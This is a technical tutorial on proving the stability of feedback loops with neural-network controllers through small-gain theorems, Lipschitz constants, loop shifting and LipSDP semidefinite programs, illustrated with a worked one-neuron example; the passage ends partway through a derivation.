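# Small-gain and incremental stability certificates from Lipschitz bounds of neural controllers

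## Feedback loops, gains and Lipschitz constants

A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that a controlled system will settle down rather than oscillate or run away. Small-gain certificates are one type, and engineers use them for neural network controllers. They represent the network by a single number, its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes. If this constant is small enough given the sensitivity of the system under control, the controller and system together are stable. With suitable definitions, engineers can also use the constant to prove incremental stability, which means that any two trajectories of the system converge to each other.

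Neural networks are attractive as controllers because they are nonlinear and can learn, but both properties make them hard to analyse. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, observed that they had mostly stayed in academic experiments because industry wanted stability guarantees that nobody could give. Such guarantees now exist, but they are hard to compute for large networks. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, describe a tradeoff. Tests that model every neuron are precise but grow too large for deep, wide networks. Tests built on a single Lipschitz bound stay small at any depth, but they can be far more pessimistic because they discard information about how the network and the physical system interact.

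### The loop and the running example

Engineers call the physical system the plant. A digital controller works in steps, so time runs k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the plant's condition at step k is a list of numbers x(k), its state: positions, speeds, temperatures. In the simplest useful case the plant is linear,

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + d(k),

where A and B are fixed matrices, u is the control input and d is an external disturbance such as a gust of wind. A neural controller, or policy, computes u(k) = f(x(k)). The network f consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a fixed activation function to every entry. Two common activation functions are tanh and the ReLU, max(0, z). The controller's output drives the plant, the plant's state feeds the controller, and that closes the loop.

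One example small enough to work by hand will serve throughout:

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + u(k), with u(k) = −max(0, x(k)).

The controller is a network with a single ReLU neuron and no biases. Without control, the plant halves its state at every step. The controller adds nothing to the next state when x(k) is negative and subtracts x(k) from it when x(k) is positive. The closed loop is therefore x(k+1) = −0.5 |x(k)|.

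| k | x(k) from x(0) = 1 | u(k) | x(k) from x(0) = −1 | u(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.0625 | 0 | −0.0625 | 0 |

Both trajectories go to zero and coincide from the first step on, but this is a property of the loop rather than of its parts. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Input–Output Stability* that stable components do not guarantee a stable loop. With the controller's sign flipped to u = +max(0, x), the same plant goes from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25, and grows without limit.

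### Why simulation does not settle the question

Simulations can miss an instability if none of them start where the loop diverges. Suppose we add one neuron to the controller, so that u = −max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 10). The controller is unchanged below x = 10. Between 10 and 40, the state still falls at every step until it drops below 10, and then converges as before. A state of exactly 40 stays there, but a state of 41 moves to 41.5, then 42.25, and diverges. Ten thousand simulations from starting states between −30 and 30 would all converge.

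Simulation can reveal instability but can't rule it out, because there are infinitely many starting states and each run stops after finitely many steps. The running example is a partial exception. Multiplying its starting state by any positive number multiplies the whole trajectory by that number, so the two columns of the table cover every case. But proving this requires the scaling argument, which fails once the extra neuron, with its threshold at 10, is added.

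A certificate is a condition on the plant and controller that can be checked with a finite calculation and that implies stability from every starting state. Nearly all practical certificates are sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a loop that fails one may still be stable. Engineers call a test conservative when some stable loops fail it.

Teel and colleagues show that a feedback loop is stable if and only if the set of all input–output pairs of one component keeps a suitable distance from the corresponding set for the other component, with inputs and outputs swapped. They add that engineers rarely apply this criterion directly because describing those sets exactly is too hard. Engineers instead use simpler sufficient conditions, such as the small-gain theorem, which requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below one.

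### Energy, gain and the Lipschitz constant

"Gain" needs a measure of how big a signal is. The energy of a signal v is the sum of |v(k)|² over all steps, and its norm ‖v‖ is the square root of the energy. Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024), in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, define the gain of a system H as the smallest γ for which some constant β gives

‖H(u)‖ ≤ γ ‖u‖ + β for every input u of finite energy.

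The constant β accounts for output that does not come from the input, such as the response to a nonzero starting state. When β = 0, γ is the largest ratio of output norm to input norm. Many texts call the gain a ratio of energies, although the energy ratio is strictly γ². Papers on discrete-time systems also use the term "ℓ₂ gain", where ℓ₂ is the space of finite-energy sequences and is unrelated to the Lipschitz constant ℓ.

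The plant in the running example has a gain of 2 from u to x. With x(0) = 0, the plant equation gives ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5 ‖x‖ + ‖u‖, because delaying a signal by one step leaves its norm unchanged. Therefore ‖x‖ ≤ 2 ‖u‖. The gain cannot be smaller than 2, because holding u = 1 for a long time drives x towards 2.

The incremental gain compares two runs instead of one. It is the largest value of

‖H(u) − H(u′)‖ / ‖u − u′‖

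over all pairs of different inputs. For a linear plant started from rest this is nothing new, since the difference between two responses is just the response to the difference, and the running plant has incremental gain 2 as well. For nonlinear systems the two gains can part company.

The Lipschitz constant is the same idea for a function with no dynamics. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the smallest ℓ such that

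|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ℓ |x − y| for all x and y.

The controller −max(0, x) has Lipschitz constant ℓ = 1. A feedforward network f is memoryless, meaning its output at step k depends only on its input at step k. For such a map, the Lipschitz constant equals the incremental gain. Squaring the Lipschitz inequality at each step and summing over the steps shows that the energy of f(u) − f(u′) is at most ℓ² times the energy of u − u′, so the gain is at most ℓ. The gain is also at least ℓ. If two input signals equal distinct numbers a and b at step 0 and agree afterwards, the norm of their output difference divided by the norm of their input difference is |f(a) − f(b)| / |a − b|, and suitable choices of a and b bring this ratio arbitrarily close to ℓ. The ratio need not reach ℓ. Chaffey and colleagues give the example of −arctan(x), which has incremental gain 1 although no pair of distinct signals attains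 the ratio 1.

The ordinary gain can be smaller. Take the two-neuron network

r(x) = 1.5 max(0, x − 1) − 1.5 max(0, x − 2),

which is zero up to x = 1, climbs to 1.5 at x = 2 and stays there. On the climb its slope is 1.5, so ℓ = 1.5. But the ratio of output to input is largest at x = 2, where it is 1.5 / 2, so the gain is only 0.75. A threshold of one lies between the two numbers, which will matter shortly.

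Fazlyab and colleagues remark that the Lipschitz constant of a neural controller bounds its gain. This holds when f(0) = 0, as setting y = 0 in the definition shows. If the network's biases make f(0) nonzero, a zero input produces a nonzero constant signal, which has infinite energy, so no finite gain exists. The incremental gain is unaffected because the constant offset f(0) cancels in the difference between two outputs.

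### Four meanings of "stable"

The oldest notion of stability concerns an equilibrium, a state where the loop remains if undisturbed. An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it remain near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. The loop in the running example has one equilibrium, x = 0, and every trajectory converges to it.

Finite gain from disturbance to output bounds the loop's response to a disturbance. With a disturbance d, the loop becomes x(k+1) = −0.5 |x(k)| + d(k), and the argument used for the plant again gives ‖x‖ ≤ 2 ‖d‖. A finite disturbance therefore produces a finite response, at most twice as large in norm.

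Incremental stability requires any two trajectories under the same external input to converge to each other, wherever they start. The definition does not refer to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues use it because biases can move a loop's equilibrium or remove it. Adding a bias of 1 to the output of the controller in the running example moves the equilibrium from 0 to 2/3. A stability proof about x = 0 then no longer applies, but the gap between two trajectories shrinks exactly as before.

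Contraction is incremental stability at an exponential rate, shown with a measure of distance that shrinks at every step. In the running loop, two trajectories x and x′ with the same disturbance satisfy

|x(k+1) − x′(k+1)| = 0.5 · | |x(k)| − |x′(k)| | ≤ 0.5 |x(k) − x′(k)|,

so the gap at least halves each time. In higher dimensions ordinary distance may grow for a while even though the trajectories converge, and the proof then needs a weighted distance.

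A loop can have a stable equilibrium and a finite gain without being incrementally stable. Suppose the network r is in a loop with a plant that passes on its input, so that x(k+1) = r(x(k)) + d(k). Since |r(x)| ≤ 0.75 |x|, every undisturbed trajectory decays to zero, and the gain from d to x is at most 4. But if d is held at 0.75, trajectories that start at 0.75 and 2.25 stay at those values and never approach each other. This is possible because the slope of r exceeds one between 1 and 2. The Lipschitz constant of r reflects that slope, but its ordinary gain doesn't, because it depends only on |r(x)|/|x|, the size of the average slope between 0 and x.

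### Lyapunov functions and matrix inequalities

The main alternative to reasoning with gains is to look for a Lyapunov function, a bowl-shaped function V of the state that has its minimum at the equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory. In the running loop, V(x) = x² works because each step cuts it to a quarter. Kretchmar notes that there is no general step-by-step method for finding such functions. The usual approach is to consider only quadratic ones, V(x) = xᵀPx with P a symmetric positive definite matrix. For a linear system x(k+1) = A x(k), the change in V over one step is xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x, so V decreases everywhere away from zero exactly when AᵀPA − P is negative definite.

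The entries of that matrix depend linearly on the unknown entries of P. A requirement of this form is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Such problems are convex, so a solver can find the global optimum instead of getting stuck at a local one, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. (Polynomial growth can still be painful when the unknowns number in the thousands.)

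A neural network is not linear, so it can enter an LMI only through inequalities that its activation functions obey. A slope restriction requires

α ≤ (φ(y) − φ(z)) / (y − z) ≤ β

for every pair of points y and z. Fazlyab and colleagues use the interval from 0 to 1 for the ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. (For the sigmoid this is correct but loose, as its slope never exceeds 1/4.) Multiplying out gives a quadratic inequality in the two differences, which is the form an LMI can absorb; LipSDP, their semidefinite program for bounding ℓ, rests on it.

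A sector bound is weaker than a slope bound because it fixes one of the two points, usually at zero, and so only keeps the graph between two lines through that point. Kretchmar used the sector from 0 to 1 for tanh because tanh(z)/z always lies in that interval. The slope and sector limits are the same for tanh and the ReLU, so the distinction is easy to overlook. They differ for r, whose slopes run from 0 to 1.5 while its graph lies in the sector from 0 to 0.75.

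### Where the idea came from

Input–output analysis of feedback goes back to the amplifier H. S. Black developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1927 and the linear design methods of Nyquist and Bode that followed. The nonlinear theory owes most to George Zames. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial survey by friends, he encountered the contraction mapping principle in a graduate mathematics course at MIT and used it in his doctoral thesis, *Nonlinear operators of system analysis* (1960), to define the gain of a system and to study when feedback equations have a unique solution.

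Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved the small-gain theorem in its lasting form. It shows that a feedback loop is bounded if its open-loop gain is below one, even if its elements are nonlinear or time-varying. He also gave parallel results for continuity instead of boundedness, which later led to the incremental versions. The second part, *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II* (Zames, 1966), dealt with a loop of one linear and one nonlinear element and added sector conditions. Zames thought the broader lesson was that one could judge a system's qualitative behaviour from "only coarse information" about it, perhaps without knowing its internal structure. This fits trained networks fairly well, although their internal structure is known exactly and the difficulty is that it is too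 complicated to use.

Neural networks entered this line of work in the 1990s. Bass and Lee (1994), in *Robust control of nonlinear systems using norm-bounded neural networks*, treated the network's output as an uncertainty of limited size, used a special algorithm to keep it below the limit, and designed a conventional controller to tolerate anything within that limit. Their companion paper, *System linearization with guaranteed stability using norm-bounded neural networks* (1994), reported successful simulations on the inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep balanced upright. Kretchmar counts this work among the first attempts to shape a network's training around a bound on its output, and explains that the stability proof used a variant of the small-gain theorem. The network learned only the mismatch between a linear model and the real plant, while the conventional controller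 controlled the plant. Kretchmar's own design let the network add its signal directly to the control input, and his analysis treated each hidden neuron as a sector-bounded uncertainty. Over the same period, Suykens, De Moor, Vandewalle and others used LMIs and quadratic Lyapunov-type functions to prove the stability of loops containing neural networks, an approach much closer to the tests that keep every neuron in the analysis.

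## The small-gain theorem applied to a neural controller

Zames wanted conditions that an engineer could check on the plant and the controller separately, before connecting them. The small-gain theorem gives the simplest one. Its ordinary version bounds the size of the signals in the loop, and its incremental version bounds the difference between the signals in two runs.

Both start from the same equation. Suppose the external input d adds to the controller's output, so that the plant receives v = f(x) + d and, starting from rest, responds with x = G(v). The letters v, x and d stand for whole signals here, and G turns a complete input sequence into a complete state sequence. Substituting one relation into the other leaves a single equation with a single unknown signal:

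v = d + f(G(v)).

### The ordinary theorem

Let γ be the plant's gain and g the controller's gain, both with zero offset. If γg < 1, every solution of the loop equation satisfies

‖v‖ ≤ ‖d‖ / (1 − γg).

The proof in LTH's *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, course notes from Lund University's engineering faculty, takes three lines. Let ‖v‖_T be the norm computed from the signal up to time T only. The plant and controller are causal, meaning their outputs never depend on later inputs, so their gain bounds also hold in this norm for every T. The loop equation then gives ‖v‖_T ≤ ‖d‖_T + γg ‖v‖_T. Collecting the ‖v‖_T terms and dividing by 1 − γg gives the bound for each T, and therefore for the whole signal. The proof uses ‖v‖_T because ‖v‖ is not known in advance to be finite, and collecting the terms requires a finite norm.

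This argument assumes that a solution exists. *Analysis of Non-Square Nonlinear MIMO Systems using Scaled Relative Graphs* (Krebbekx, Tóth and Das, 2025) therefore assumes that the loop is well-posed, meaning that every external input produces exactly one response and that response depends only on the past. The assumption can fail even when the gains are small. If the earlier network 1.5 max(0, x − 1) − 1.5 max(0, x − 2), which has a gain of 0.75, is connected to a plant that passes on its input without delay, and d is held at 0.75, the loop equation has three solutions, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. All three are within the bound of 3, but the theorem doesn't determine which one occurs. This can't happen in a digital loop like the running example, because the plant takes one step to respond and each state follows from the one before.

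### The incremental theorem and its proof

Now let γ be the plant's incremental gain, which for a linear plant is the same number as before, and let ℓ be the controller's Lipschitz constant. Assume for the moment that f(0) = 0. If γℓ < 1, then every finite-energy input d produces exactly one finite-energy solution v, and two inputs d and d′ produce solutions that satisfy

‖v − v′‖ ≤ ‖d − d′‖ / (1 − γℓ).

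The proof treats the loop equation as a fixed-point problem. For a fixed d, the map K(v) = d + f(G(v)) sends a guess v at the plant's input once around the loop and returns a new guess. A solution of the loop equation is a signal that K leaves unchanged.

Apply K to two different guesses v and w. The input d is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

‖K(v) − K(w)‖ = ‖f(G(v)) − f(G(w))‖ ≤ ℓ ‖G(v) − G(w)‖ ≤ γℓ ‖v − w‖.

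One trip around the loop thus shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least the factor c = γℓ, which is below one. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. (The word here concerns guesses at an entire signal. It does not yet mean that two trajectories approach each other as time passes.)

Banach's fixed-point theorem completes the argument. We apply K repeatedly, starting from any guess v₀. Each change is at most c times the previous one in norm, so after n rounds the remaining changes together have norm at most cⁿ ‖v₁ − v₀‖ / (1 − c), which goes to zero. The space of finite-energy signals is complete, so the guesses converge to a finite-energy signal v, and K leaves v unchanged. Any fixed point w satisfies ‖v − w‖ ≤ c ‖v − w‖, which forces w = v because c < 1.

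The gain bound takes one more line. Subtracting the loop equations for d and d′ gives ‖v − v′‖ ≤ ‖d − d′‖ + γℓ ‖v − v′‖, and rearranging gives the stated inequality. The states are the plant's response to v, so

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ / (1 − γℓ) · ‖d − d′‖.

Krebbekx and colleagues prove the theorem for components with different numbers of inputs and outputs, which is the usual case in control. For example, a controller might read four measurements and drive two thrusters. Unlike the ordinary theorem, the incremental one does not assume well-posedness, because its conclusion includes the existence of a unique solution.

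If biases make f(0) ≠ 0, the constant offset has infinite energy, so K no longer maps finite-energy signals to finite-energy signals. For causal components, the same argument still works on steps 0 to T, where every signal has a finite norm. The bound on differences then holds with the same constant for every T, even if the energy of each signal grows without bound as T increases.

Different starting states are covered too. When the plant is linear, its state is the response to v plus a free response, the motion from the starting state with no input at all. Take two runs with the same d, and let F be the difference between their free responses. Then ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ ‖v − v′‖ + ‖F‖, while ‖v − v′‖ ≤ ℓ ‖x − x′‖, and combining these gives

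‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F‖ / (1 − γℓ).

If the plant is stable, F has finite energy, so the squared gaps between the two trajectories have a finite sum. The gaps therefore go to zero, which is incremental stability.

### Why the product has to stay strictly below one

The bound has 1 − γℓ in its denominator, so it allows the loop to amplify differences in v tenfold when γℓ = 0.9 and a hundredfold when γℓ = 0.99. When γℓ = 1, the bound no longer limits amplification, and some loops fail. For example, if f(x) = x and the plant's output equals its input, the equation v = d + v has no solution unless d = 0.

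Chaffey and colleagues give a subtler case, based on −arctan(x), whose incremental gain of 1 no pair of signals attains. Every trip around the loop does bring two guesses closer together, so it might seem that an argument like Banach's should still work. It doesn't, because no single factor below one covers all pairs. In unity negative feedback the loop equation becomes

v − arctan(v) = d.

For small v, the left side is close to v³/3, so v is much larger than the input. An input of about 0.00033 gives v = 0.1, which is roughly 300 times as large. An input a thousand times smaller gives v = 0.01, and the ratio rises to about 30,000. The ratio grows without bound as the input shrinks, so the loop has infinite incremental gain even though it has a unique solution at every instant.

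A tanh neuron behaves the same way, since tanh is also nearly x − x³/3 around zero. Consider the loop x(k+1) = tanh(x(k)), where the plant is a one-step delay with gain 1 and the controller has ℓ = 1. Its trajectories converge to zero, but x(k) shrinks only like √(3/(2k)), so a run that starts at 1 is still near 0.012 after ten thousand steps. That trajectory has infinite energy, so a loop exactly at the limit can converge and still have no finite gain.

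### The direct test on the running example

The plant x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + u(k) has gain 2, and the controller u = −max(0, x) has Lipschitz bound ℓ = 1. Their product is 2, well above the small-gain limit of 1, so the loop fails the test even though the distance between any two of its trajectories at least halves at every step.

The test fails even though the gain of 2 and ℓ = 1 are both exact, because the same numbers also describe the loop with u = +max(0, x), which diverges. They don't capture the direction in which the controller pushes, so a valid test that uses only these two numbers must reject both loops. For this plant, the test accepts any controller with ℓ < 0.5. That limit can't be raised without more information about the controller, because u = 0.5x has ℓ = 0.5 and gives x(k+1) = x(k), which never decays.

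LTH illustrates the same loss with a second-order continuous-time plant, again with gain 2, under the linear feedback u = −Ky, where y is the plant's output. The small-gain theorem proves stability for K below 1/2, while the Nyquist criterion, an exact frequency-based test for linear loops, proves it for every K ≥ 0.

### Loop shifting

The direction can be put back into the analysis by splitting the controller. Since max(0, x) = 0.5x + 0.5|x|, the controller in the running example is

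u = −0.5x + r, with r = −0.5|x|.

The controller's linear part, −0.5 x(k), can be moved into the plant. The shifted plant is x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) − 0.5 x(k) + r(k) = r(k), a pure one-step delay with gain 1. The remainder r has ℓ = 0.5, so the product of the gains is now 0.5 and the loop passes the small-gain test. The physical loop is the same, because the plant still receives the same u at every step and only the analyst's division between plant and controller has changed.

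The theorem gives a gain from d to x of at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, which matches the bound derived earlier by hand. No smaller bound is possible, because the state approaches −2 if d stays at −1.

The choice of −0.5 is not arbitrary. The controller's slopes run from −1 to 0, and subtracting the middle slope leaves a remainder with slopes from −0.5 to 0.5, the smallest possible ℓ. More generally, one can move −cx into the plant for any number c:

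| c | Shifted plant | Its gain | ℓ of the remainder | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + r(k) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | x(k+1) = 0.25 x(k) + r(k) | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | x(k+1) = r(k) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | x(k+1) = −0.25 x(k) + r(k) | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | x(k+1) = −0.5 x(k) + r(k) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Any c strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 works. In this example, the same c minimises both the plant's gain and the remainder's ℓ. With several states and inputs, c becomes a matrix, and the choice that minimises ℓ may not minimise the plant's gain.

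Shifting helps only because it uses a fact about the controller beyond the Lipschitz bound ℓ = 1. With that bound alone, the slopes could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the middle slope would be zero and there would be nothing to shift. The shifted test also still rejects the dangerous loop with u = +max(0, x), because subtracting −0.5x leaves a remainder with slopes between 0.5 and 1.5, which makes the product 1.5.

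The fixed-point iteration from the proof behaves differently in the two loops. Let the external input be a single pulse, d = (1, 0, 0, …), and start from the guess v = 0. In the shifted loop, the successive guesses begin (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, −0.5, 0, 0) and (1, −0.5, −0.25, 0), and the changes have norms 1, 0.5 and 0.25. In the unshifted loop, the first change has norm 1 and the second about 1.15, so K is not a contraction and Banach's theorem does not apply, although the iteration still reaches the exact answer on its third round.

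LTH uses the middle slope to prove a classical result for nonlinear feedback u = −f(y), where f(y)/y lies between 0 and K. Moving the slope K/2 into the plant leaves a remainder of gain at most K/2. For the second-order plant above, the direct small-gain test accepts K up to 1/2, while the shifted test accepts K up to 4.

### Unstable plants

For an unstable plant, shifting is the only way to use the theorem. For example, in the plant x(k+1) = 1.5 x(k) + u(k), a single input pulse of size 1 produces the states 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on. The output has infinite energy even though the input's energy is finite, so the plant's gain is infinite and no positive ℓ satisfies the small-gain condition.

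A better gain calculation could not make the small-gain test certify a loop with an unstable plant. A test that accepts every controller with Lipschitz constant up to ℓ also accepts u = 0, whose constant is zero. With u = 0 the loop is just the unstable plant, so a valid test must fail. LTH states the same restriction in terms of slopes. If the plant is unstable, the lower and upper slope limits must have the same sign, because otherwise the permitted range includes zero feedback.

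A network can nevertheless control this plant. The two-neuron controller

u = max(0, −x) − 2 max(0, x)

has slope −1 for negative x and −2 for positive x, and it produces the closed loop x(k+1) = −0.5|x(k)|, the same as in the running example. Its middle slope is −1.5. Moving −1.5x into the plant leaves a one-step delay with gain 1 and the remainder −0.5|x| with ℓ = 0.5, and the loop passes.

Engineers often build controllers in this split form from the start. Wang and colleagues study a 12-kilogram spacecraft that docks with another in orbit. Without control it has no finite gain, because a brief push leaves it drifting after the thruster stops. They design a linear–quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. They then add the output of a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to supply a bounded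 nonlinear correction. They treat the regulator as part of the plant, so only the network counts as the remainder. They also allow for an error of up to 5% in each thruster's gain.

With the tightest Lipschitz bound on the controller, an incremental small-gain test in matrix-inequality form certifies an incremental gain of at most 1.79 from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's motion. Looser Lipschitz bounds raise this figure to as much as 2.10. A test that keeps every neuron in the model certifies 1.15. Describing the controller by its Lipschitz bound alone therefore gives a looser bound on the gain here, but still certifies the loop.

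### What a passing test proves

The controller can be written as u = Kx + r, where K is now the matrix of the linear part and r is the remainder. If r satisfies the gain limit, so does a remainder of zero. A passing test therefore also covers the controller u = Kx, so the linear part must stabilise the plant by itself. The certificate can prove that the rest of the network does not destabilise an already stable loop, but not that it stabilises an unstable one.

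The linear part can be taken from the network itself. In the example with the unstable plant, the slope −1.5 was the midpoint of the network's range of slopes, and there was no separate controller. But the proof still needs a stabilising linear controller close enough to the network. If none exists, the test fails for every shift, however well the network performs.

The main result of Chaffey and colleagues relaxes the gain limit but still depends on a stable starting point. They multiply the feedback by a factor τ, then raise τ from 0 to 1 in small steps, applying the incremental small-gain theorem at each step. If the closed loop's incremental gain stays below the same bound for every τ, the steps can all be the same size, and finitely many are enough to reach τ = 1. The product of the two original gains may then exceed one.

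In the unshifted running example with u = −τ max(0, x), the slopes of the closed loop stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for every τ from 0 to 1, so its incremental gain never exceeds 2. Any increase in τ smaller than 1/2 therefore preserves incremental stability, and the path 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1 reaches the full controller in three steps. This certifies a loop that the direct test rejected. The hard part is now finding a gain bound that holds along the whole path, which was easy here only because the slopes of the closed loop were known. The plant must also still be stable on its own, because the path starts at τ = 0, where the controller has no effect.

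### One test for a whole family of controllers

The small-gain test covers every controller that meets its gain bound, which makes it pessimistic about a single network but useful when the network is not yet known. After the shift, the plant in the running example has gain 1, so every remainder with ℓ < 1 passes. This includes every network, of any depth or width, whose slopes stay within a fixed interval strictly inside the range from −1.5 to 0.5. If the weights change, they don't need to be checked again unless the slopes leave that interval.

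Jin and Lavaei (2018) build on this property in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error. Its weights change while it is driving the plant, so a proof for one set of weights soon stops applying. Jin and Lavaei limit how strongly each output of the policy may respond to each input, with a plain Lipschitz bound as a special case, and solve a semidefinite program that checks those limits against the plant. If the check succeeds, the loop has a finite gain as long as the policy stays within the limits, however its weights change. They treat the random exploration added to the control signal as an external input of finite energy, so the same result bounds its effect.

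They contrast this with earlier analyses of small networks in reinforcement learning, which needed the exact weights and had to recalculate the region of safe weights at each iteration. Like the small-gain test, their theorem requires a plant that is stable without the policy. They consider this condition mild because many physical systems already have a controller that stabilises them but doesn't perform especially well, so learning can be used to improve performance.

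Switching between controllers can make the closed loop unstable even if each controller would stabilize it alone. Suppose one linear controller makes the closed loop (x₁, x₂) → (2x₂, 0) and another makes it (x₁, x₂) → (0, 2x₁). Either one, used alone, brings every state to zero within two steps, but alternating between them can multiply the state by four every two steps. A gain limit rules this out because the proof applies the bound on the controller at each step and doesn't assume that the controller stays the same between steps.

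Learning creates a problem for the incremental version, whose proof compares f(x) with f(x′) and so assumes that both runs use the same controller at the same step. This is still true if the weights change on a fixed schedule. But if the weights depend on data from the run, two runs from different starting states soon have different networks, and ℓ no longer bounds the difference between their outputs. The ordinary bound, that the output is never larger than ℓ|x|, still holds as long as every version of the network outputs zero at x = 0. Jin and Lavaei's guarantee is of this ordinary kind, with the equilibrium fixed at zero.

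## Computing a Lipschitz bound by semidefinite programming

The small-gain test requires a guaranteed upper bound on the controller's Lipschitz constant ℓ. If the value used is too low, the test can pass a loop that diverges. Sampling is therefore unsuitable, because the largest ratio of output change to input change among sampled pairs of inputs is only a lower bound on ℓ. SeqLip, a 2018 estimator that uses a greedy search, is also unsuitable because it may return less than the true constant, as Fazlyab and colleagues point out.

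### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The oldest safe bound takes one multiplication per layer. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is its largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch a vector. It is therefore the Lipschitz constant of the map from x to Wx. The ReLU and tanh both have Lipschitz constant 1. If one function enlarges differences at most threefold and the next at most twofold, the two in sequence enlarge them at most sixfold. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the general rule in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A network with weight matrices W₁ to W_m therefore satisfies

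ℓ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_m‖.

For other activation functions, each layer also multiplies the bound by the activation's Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work used 1 for the sigmoid instead of 1/4. In a network with three sigmoid layers, that mistake alone makes the bound 64 times too large.

The norm product costs almost nothing to compute. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, needed less than 0.1 seconds for each of 50 random networks with up to 50 layers. But it is often far too high, and the remainder from the running example shows why. As a ReLU network, that remainder is

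r(x) = −0.5|x| = −0.5 max(0, x) − 0.5 max(0, −x).

The first layer sends x to the pair (x, −x), so W₁ is a column with entries 1 and −1 and norm √2. The second layer is the row W₂ = (−0.5, −0.5), with norm √0.5. The product of the norms is 1, twice the network's true Lipschitz constant of 0.5. The shifted plant has gain 1, so with this bound the product of the gains is exactly 1 and the loop fails the small-gain test.

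The two norms describe worst cases that can't happen together. The second layer responds most strongly when both hidden neurons rise by the same amount, but the first layer always pushes their inputs in opposite directions. If we replace the ReLU with the absolute value, which also has Lipschitz constant 1, the worst cases coincide. The same weights then give −0.5|x| − 0.5|−x| = −|x|, and the norm product of 1.0 is exact. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out more generally that the norm product holds for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and doesn't use the fact that the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never slope downwards. A better bound has to use that fact.

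Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is impractical. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons stay active, so one could in principle compute the slope in every such region and take the largest, but a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activity patterns to check. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites Virmaux and Scaman (2018) for the result that the problem is NP-hard, which leads most computer scientists to believe that no algorithm can solve it quickly for every network.

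### LipSDP for one hidden layer

LipSDP, the semidefinite program of Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces each activation function with an inequality about its slope. Consider a network f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ applies the activation function to each entry. For two inputs x and y, let Δx = x − y, and let Δvᵢ and Δzᵢ be the corresponding differences in the input and output of hidden neuron i. The biases cancel, so Δv = W₁Δx, and the network's outputs differ by W₂Δz.

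A slope between 0 and 1 means that Δzᵢ has the same sign as Δvᵢ, or is zero, and is no larger in size. In one inequality,

Δzᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

(The absolute value violates this wherever it slopes downwards, since Δzᵢ = −Δvᵢ makes the left side negative.) Multiply each neuron's inequality by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is any nonnegative number, and add the results. The sum

S = 2λ₁ Δz₁(Δv₁ − Δz₁) + 2λ₂ Δz₂(Δv₂ − Δz₂) + …

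is nonnegative for every pair of inputs. Now suppose that some choice of ℓ and the multipliers λᵢ makes

|W₂Δz|² − ℓ²|Δx|² + S ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δz, including combinations that the network could never produce. For the combinations it does produce, S is nonnegative, so the first two terms together can't be positive. That leaves |W₂Δz| ≤ ℓ|Δx|, which says that ℓ bounds the Lipschitz constant.

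It remains to find such numbers. After substituting W₁Δx for Δv, the left side of the condition is a quadratic expression in Δx and Δz. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix with the multipliers λᵢ on its diagonal. The coefficients form this matrix:

| | Δx | Δz |
|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | −ℓ²I | W₁ᵀΛ |
| **Δz** | ΛW₁ | W₂ᵀW₂ − 2Λ |

The condition holds for all Δx and Δz exactly when this matrix is negative semidefinite, meaning that the quadratic expression is never positive. The unknowns ℓ² and λᵢ enter the matrix linearly, so the constraint is a linear matrix inequality, and minimising ℓ² subject to it is a semidefinite program. Solving it gives the smallest ℓ provable by this argument.

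### The running example by hand

For −0.5|x|, the two hidden neurons play symmetrical roles, so give both the same multiplier λ. Their inputs change by Δx and −Δx. The left side of the condition becomes

0.25(Δz₁ + Δz₂)² − ℓ²Δx² + 2λΔx(Δz₁ − Δz₂) − 2λ(Δz₁² + Δz₂²).

In terms of the sum p = Δz₁ + Δz₂ and the difference q = Δz₁ − Δz₂, this is

(0.25 − λ)p² − λ(q − Δx)² + (λ − ℓ²)Δx².
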